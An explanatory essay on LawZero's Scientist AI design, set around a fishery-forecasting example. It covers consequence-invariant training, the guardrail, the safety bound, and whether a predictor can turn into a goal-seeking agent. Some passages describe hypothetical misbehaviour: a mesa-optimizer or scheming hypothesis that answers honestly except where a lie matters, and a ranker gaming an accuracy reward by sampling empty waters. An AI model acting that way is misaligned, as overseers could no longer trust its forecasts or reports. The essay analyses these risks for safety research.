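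The test needs refining for forecasters, because any forecaster that keeps learning will change its forecast if skippers start reacting differently to it, since the facts have changed. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a "critic" that only tries to predict a reward accurately, which their method classifies as an agent whose goal is accuracy. To find out whether a system steers what happens at sea, one can change only the effects of forecasts it is not publishing. Suppose B is in use at 0.95, and a low forecast would now leave the chance of collapse at 0.02 instead of 0.2.

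| System | Forecast before | Forecast after |
|---|---|---|
| Version B, frozen | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Version B, still learning from its own outcomes | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| The agency, keeping the more accurate of A and B | 0.95 | 0.02 |

Nothing has changed in the waters where B publishes, so nothing causes B to change. The agency tries both versions again, finds A more accurate, and changes the forecast. Only the agency's choice depends on what would have happened under a different forecast. The steering is therefore in the loop that contains the agency, and someone who examined version B alone would find none. A counterfactual oracle also passes this test, because its answer does not depend on how readers would react to it.

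Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on which variables the investigator includes. If the investigator leaves out the choice between versions, the loop looks like an ordinary forecaster with a good record. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) notes that Kenton and colleagues' method can find an agent in one drawing of a causal model and none in another drawing of essentially the same model. It proposes a continuous measure instead of a yes-or-no answer. A continuous measure suits forecasters because the gain from steering was about ninety times larger in the race than in the example with warnings.

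### A ranker that chooses its own experiments

The ranker has more influence if it also decides what data to collect. In the example with three causes, it gave warm water a probability of 0.57 and overfishing 0.24. Suppose a study of larvae in tanks would settle whether warm water was the cause, and closing half the coast for two years would settle whether overfishing was. On average, the tank study would remove 0.99 bits of uncertainty and the closure would remove 0.79.

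If the agency rewards information, the ranker chooses the tanks. With slightly different probabilities, it would close the coast and put crews out of work for two years, because the reward doesn't account for the crews or the fish. Choosing such experiments is control by the standard that *Selection vs Control* applies to slot machines. The ranker is still searching for the true hypothesis, but it now changes the sea to do so.

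Rewarding accuracy on the new data would be worse. The ranker could then score well by repeatedly sampling a bay known to be empty and predicting a catch of zero. It would learn nothing, but the agency would record a steady improvement. If closed waters were easier to predict than fished ones, training would also favour closures, whether or not they helped to explain the decline.

Letting a system choose experiments is harmless when the experiments are imaginary, as they were in the ProteinWorld tests that Filbry and colleagues ran in 2026. In the leukaemia study, Co-Scientist ranked the drugs, but oncologists decided which ones to test. Similarly, the fishery agency could have the ranker estimate how informative each study would be and let the regulator choose. The estimates would still influence her, so the agency would also have to avoid rewarding the ranker based on which studies she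 picks.

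## Can a predictor be trained so that it only selects?

Training does not reward a ranker for steering the fish stock if nothing in that training depends on the effects of its reports at sea. In July 2026, LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, released a design for a much more general predictor trained in this way, along with a mathematical argument for its safety. The announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), acknowledges that the argument rests on assumptions and is not a guarantee.

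LawZero calls the design Scientist AI. An earlier version appeared in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which names three ingredients of dangerous agency: intelligence, goals, and affordances, meaning the ways a system can act on the world. The paper defines a system as having a goal if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing. An ordinarily trained classifier has no such preference, but it would have one if its designers gave one class double weight. Scientist AI is meant to be highly intelligent, with few affordances and no goals.

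### The parts of the system

Much human text comes from people pursuing goals, and a network that learns to imitate the text may also learn to imitate the pursuit of goals. LawZero therefore wants to rewrite the text before training, a step it calls contextualization. If an inspector writes that nobody landed illegal herring this year, the rewritten data record only that the inspector wrote this, with the date and source. The network has to estimate how probable the claim is. Only direct measurements, computed results and proven statements go in as facts. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. A network trained on the raw text would learn to repeat the claim, while one trained on contextualized text would mostly learn more about the people who make it.

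The Predictor is a network that takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of rain in Montréal on 1 January 2030, for which the Predictor returns 0.05. Training pushes the Predictor towards the Bayesian posterior for a fixed dataset. Its task is therefore like the fish-stock ranker's, but covers any true-or-false statement that fits in a sentence. The Predictor keeps no memory between questions.

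The Explainer generates other statements that might help answer a question. If the agency asks whether warm water contributed to the decline, the Explainer might generate "there was a heatwave during spawning". Suppose the Predictor gives the heatwave a probability of 0.7, and gives warm water 0.75 if there was a heatwave and 0.15 if there wasn't. The weighted average for warm water is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.57. In practice, the system would estimate such averages from a few random samples.

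Fornasiere and colleagues compare this arrangement to a proof system in which an untrusted prover makes arguments and a trusted verifier checks them. The Explainer may propose misleading statements, because only the Predictor assigns them probabilities. A bad Explainer could still make the Predictor's answers worse, because a real Predictor reasons better from some statements than from others. If the Predictor were perfect, the choice of statements would not change the average.

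The scaffold is the ordinary code that queries the Predictor and determines which answers to release. Before releasing an answer, it uses the Predictor as a guardrail to estimate the probability of a particular harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. It compares the two probabilities in log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). In the race to fish before a closure, publishing a forecast of 0.95 makes the probability of collapse 0.95, or 2.94 in log-odds. If the probability without a forecast is 0.2, or −1.39 in log-odds, publishing raises the log-odds by 4.33. If the limit on this increase were 0.5, the scaffold would withhold the forecast.

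In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but the guardrail estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the user gets no answer. The rule depends on silence being the safe option, so a hospital waiting for a diagnosis would need a different rule.

### Training that ignores consequences

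Bengio and colleagues require that no loss, update or choice of checkpoint (a saved version of the network) depend on the real, predicted or desired effects of releasing the Predictor's answers. The agency couldn't try versions A and B in the herring bays and keep the one with the smaller error, though it could compare them on surveys it already had. The Predictor may still learn to predict the effects of its own answers, and training can penalize it for predicting them wrongly, but not for giving answers that have effects.

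Bengio and colleagues state the requirement formally as a symmetry. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats two networks the same way when they differ only by a swap of possible futures that leaves the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged. Training that rewarded a network for bringing about one of two equally probable futures would fail this requirement, because swapping the futures would change the reward. Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact Bayesian posterior meets the requirement.

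In the main example, a marker moves one step left or right along a line. Its chance of moving right equals the published forecast if that forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4, so every forecast in that range is correct. A Predictor could therefore steer the marker towards +10 by publishing 3/4 whenever it was below 10 and 1/4 whenever it was above, and its forecasts would still be correct. But swapping left and right turns +10 into −10, so a consequence-invariant Predictor that pulls the marker towards +10 on one side of zero must pull it equally hard towards −10 on the other.

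The symmetry doesn't rule out pulling the marker towards zero, because that looks the same in a mirror. The protection depends on how many such symmetries the real world has. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but don't analyze it. The symmetry may offer herring little protection, for example, because an empty sea isn't a mirror image of a full one.

### A separate answer for each forecast

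The Predictor also has to handle forecasts that change what they predict. Bengio and colleagues treat a published forecast as an intervention. In the race, the agency would ask separately how probable a collapse is if it publishes 0.95 and if it publishes 0.2. The correct answers are 0.95 and 0.2, respectively. Each question has only one correct answer, so the Predictor never has to choose between the two futures.

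Intervening is different from observing. If old records show that the agency once published an alarming forecast, the stock was probably already in trouble, because the agency would have based the forecast on a bad survey. Publishing an alarming forecast tomorrow can't change what past surveys found. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that a hypothetical release change only the Predictor's estimates of the future.

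To teach the Predictor these effects, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest training it on practice questions made from pieces of causal models, and on small artificial situations in which forecasts do affect outcomes. They call evaluating such hypothetical questions accurately an open problem. The agency, for example, has no record of how skippers respond to a forecast it has never published.

The scaffold then chooses which forecast to publish. Both 0.2 and 0.95 would be accurate if published, and the scaffold may choose between them by any explicit criterion that people can audit. If the criterion is the lower predicted risk of harm, it publishes 0.2. One objection is that this only moves the steering from the network to the scaffold. Bengio and colleagues accept that the whole system may be an agent even if the Predictor isn't. The advantage is that a person can read and change the line of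 code that favors the stock's survival.

Fornasiere and colleagues mention an alternative that ignores consequences, which is to pick the least committal forecast about the future. If this means the forecast with the highest entropy, the scaffold would publish 0.2 (0.72 bits) rather than 0.95 (0.29 bits). But if calm skippers left the stock with only a 0.02 chance of collapse, the low forecast would be 0.02 (0.14 bits), and the scaffold would publish 0.95 and start the panic. Ignoring consequences can therefore still lead to disaster, which is a good reason to let the scaffold take them into account.

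### The safety bound

Training might still produce a harmful Predictor by accident, and the paper's main theorem limits the probability of that. The designers first name a harm, such as the collapse of the stock. A Predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of that harm by more than a chosen amount, compared with a system that never answers. This increase is calculated from the exact posterior, so a hazard that can't be inferred from the data doesn't count.

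Bengio and colleagues sort Predictors into bands with similar training loss. They then prove that, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest fraction of Predictors that are dangerous in any band before training, when the networks have random weights. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a band. The example below uses two bands and made-up numbers, with C_bad set to 50.

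| Loss | Share of trained Predictors | Dangerous before training | Dangerous after training, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 1 in a million | 50 in a million |
| High | 10% | 4 in a million | 200 in a million |

Weighting the last column by the shares gives at most 65 dangerous Predictors in a million. The theorem treats every band as if it were the worst one, which gives 50 × 4 = 200 in a million, or 1 in 5,000. If training could multiply the fraction by 250,000 instead of 50, the bound would be 1, which is uninformative.

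The proof is a few lines of algebra and doesn't use consequence-invariance. The theorem would also cover a network trained by reinforcement learning if someone could bound C_bad, but that bound might be enormous. Consequence-invariance matters because it gives a reason to expect a small C_bad.

### Are the two factors small?

The argument for a tiny R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm 100 users, with 100 critical moments for each. For that harm to happen, the Predictor would have to judge a harmful reply safe at all 10,000 moments. If 1% of Predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They offer this calculation only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

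The weak point is the assumption that errors are independent. The network that inferred illegal catches whenever landing records had gaps would make the same mistake at every port that had laid off its clerks. Likewise, a Predictor with a single flaw in how it judges harm to a vulnerable person might misjudge all 10,000 moments. If 1% of Predictors had that flaw, the dangerous fraction would be 1%. The Predictor also serves as its own guardrail, so one flaw could affect both an answer and the check on it.

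Bengio and colleagues reply that a systematic misunderstanding should conflict with paraphrases, implications and other evidence, which would raise the loss. They also require safety questions to have at least a minimum weight in training. This should catch mistakes that affect many kinds of questions, but would work less well for a mistake confined to situations that the training questions rarely describe.

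An appendix gives a geometric version of the rarity argument. Suppose a Predictor answers 10,000 questions, of which 100 matter for a particular harm, and its errors have a fixed total size but a random direction. On average, 1% of the squared error falls on those 100 questions. By the paper's formula, the chance that 5% or more falls on them is below 1 in 10^89. According to the appendix, however, the errors that matter may not be rare if they lie in directions that barely affect the loss, because a band then contains many networks that make them.

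The case for a small C_bad is that training gets no signal pointing towards dangerous Predictors. It can concentrate on them only if danger correlates with something that influences the optimizer, such as the gradient or curvature of the loss. Bengio and colleagues propose checking whether such features predict danger among networks with the same loss. If they do, C_bad may be large.

Neither factor can be computed directly. Red teams could disprove that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but failing to find any wouldn't prove there are none. Sampling is also difficult because a network with random weights almost never has a low loss, and the low-loss bands matter most in use.

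| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| The bound holds if C_bad is finite | Proved |
| Training can't multiply the dangerous fraction without limit | Required |
| Both factors are small | Argued informally |
| The trained network comes close to the posterior | Assumed |
| Statements mean to the network what they mean to people | Assumed |
| The exact posterior, behind its guardrail, would stay within the harm limit | Assumed |

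The last assumption could fail if small effects accumulate. Suppose the guardrail allows any answer that adds less than 0.1 to the log-odds of harm, and each answer adds 0.05. If these effects add up, 100 answers raise a 1% risk to 60%, even though each one passes the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a system could keep a running risk budget across answers.

### Could a goal arise without a reward?

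A network might become what Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer, running an internal search to pursue its own objective while predicting well enough to go unnoticed. Bengio and colleagues reply that, whatever its internal mechanism, the network would have to make a coordinated set of errors to do harm. Those errors would raise its loss, and they should be rare among networks with the same loss.

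Krueger and colleagues' experiments give the design some support, because consequence-invariance forbids the kind of outer loop that exposed the hidden incentive there. The reply is weaker against a network that answers honestly nearly everywhere and gives false answers only in the few cases where they matter, since its average loss could be very low. The rarity argument covers only harms that require many errors or very large ones, so it matters whether a few false answers would be enough to cause harm.

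A network could also use knowledge that it never states. Researchers call the problem of extracting such knowledge "eliciting latent knowledge". Suppose the Predictor picks up signs of illegal fishing in the catch data and lowers its forecast for the stock, but assigns "there was illegal fishing" a probability of only 0.1. The design discourages this in two ways. When the data include a record of someone making a claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among its proposed explanations, and training penalizes inconsistent probabilities. If the low forecast makes sense only when illegal fishing is probable, the mismatch adds to the loss. Bengio and colleagues concede that this solves only part of the problem, because some internal representations may not correspond to any statement.

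Another difficulty is that if the agency publishes 0.95 and the stock collapses, the collapse goes into the records used to train the next Predictor. Bengio and colleagues allow this as long as the collapse enters as an ordinary observation in a later training run. Nothing in the current run rewards the Predictor for shaping future data. The authors also forbid using deployment results to select which future Predictors to keep.

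That second rule is hard to keep. An agency selects for consequences when it replaces forecasters with poor public records, and so do customers when they move to the company with the best forecasting record. The market can therefore select for consequences even if the algorithm fully meets the requirement.

### Hypotheses that contain agents

Many good hypotheses describe agents. "Illegal catches" describes people who plan and lie, and the Predictor can estimate how much herring they took without having their goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* discusses a stranger possibility that Paul Christiano raised in 2016. The posterior may include hypotheses that explain the data but also contain hidden goals. One might describe an agent that has predicted every survey correctly so far and will lie about the next one. If the Predictor gave this hypothesis enough weight, the lie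 would affect its answer.

The 2025 paper has two replies. The first is that its prior favours short hypotheses, halving the probability for each extra bit of description. Ten bits of instructions for a schemer would therefore divide the prior probability by 2^10 = 1,024, and a real scheme would probably need many more bits. The second is that plotting takes computation. A network with limited computation that used some of it to plot would predict the data less well, which would lower the hypothesis's likelihood.

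If an honest hypothesis and its scheming copy have predicted every survey equally well, the copy has about 0.1% of their combined weight, so it can move a forecast by at most about 0.1 percentage points. But the penalty is fixed, so better predictions can offset it. If the scheming hypothesis assigned twice the probability that the honest one did to each of ten survey results, the two would have equal weight.

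The reply also assumes that a scheming hypothesis is an honest one with something added. A description of a clever agent that works out how fish stocks behave might be shorter than a full description of the fish, and the penalty would then favour the schemer. The computing argument is similarly uncertain, because a Predictor has to model skippers and regulators who make plans, so it needs some ability to simulate planning anyway.

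More data helps only partly. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) proves that, under its conditions and with unlimited data, the posterior almost surely ends up giving all its weight to the true theory if that theory had any prior probability. But with finite data, such as forty surveys, a schemer who plans to lie about the next one can still have a perfect record.

Bengio and colleagues add that people could detect a posterior dominated by such a hypothesis. They could ask for the explanation behind an answer and find the schemer in it. The posterior would also predict the schemer's harms, so the guardrail would withhold more answers. Both signs would appear if the hypothesis describes the schemer openly. The remaining danger is a network whose explanations look harmless and whose harm estimates are too low. For that case, Bengio and colleagues rely on the rarity argument.

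### A classifier of chess moves

When the 2025 paper came out, a reader objected to its contrast between a chess program and a classifier. The reader argued that a network trained only to classify chess moves by quality would become a player as soon as people called its outputs "moves" instead of "classifications", although nothing inside the network had changed. The reader concluded that being able to describe a system as a mere predictor shows very little.

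Another reader answered that an agent's outputs have to depend on how people will respond to them, while a truthful system's outputs don't. If the person moving the pieces started playing whichever move the network rated worst, a network optimizing to win would start rating bad moves highly so that the person would play good ones. A classifier would keep rating moves as before, even though this would lose the game.

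This reply shows that the classifier itself isn't steering, but the objection still applies to the larger system. Most people would play the top-rated move, and the classifier combined with that rule could play very strong chess. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges the general danger that a user could build an agent by repeatedly asking Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve some goal, and then doing it. The paper proposes using another instance of the system to screen such requests, along with laws and other controls on use.

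Whether the classifier's training satisfies the consequence rule also depends on the source of the quality labels. It does if engineers label moves from a fixed collection of old games, but not if the classifier's own ratings determine how new games go and engineers reward it for the wins. Networks trained in these two ways might rate the same opening move identically, but only the second kind of training rewards ratings that win games even if they are inaccurate.

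### From the design to a working system

Bengio and colleagues report no experiments with a trained Scientist AI. They state what contextualization must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm for it. They also leave tests of their assumptions about language to future work. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the project as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales, but give no results.

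The 2025 paper also proposed a quicker plan, which was to fine-tune an existing language model as a guardrail. The full design avoids starting from a language model, but Bengio and colleagues say that fine-tuning one on contextualized data could still show whether the approach improves safety and accuracy. However, their argument for a small R_shell assumes that training starts from random weights, where coordinated behaviour of any kind is rare. A language model has already learned to imitate people who pursue goals, so a good result from a fine-tuned model wouldn't show that this argument holds.
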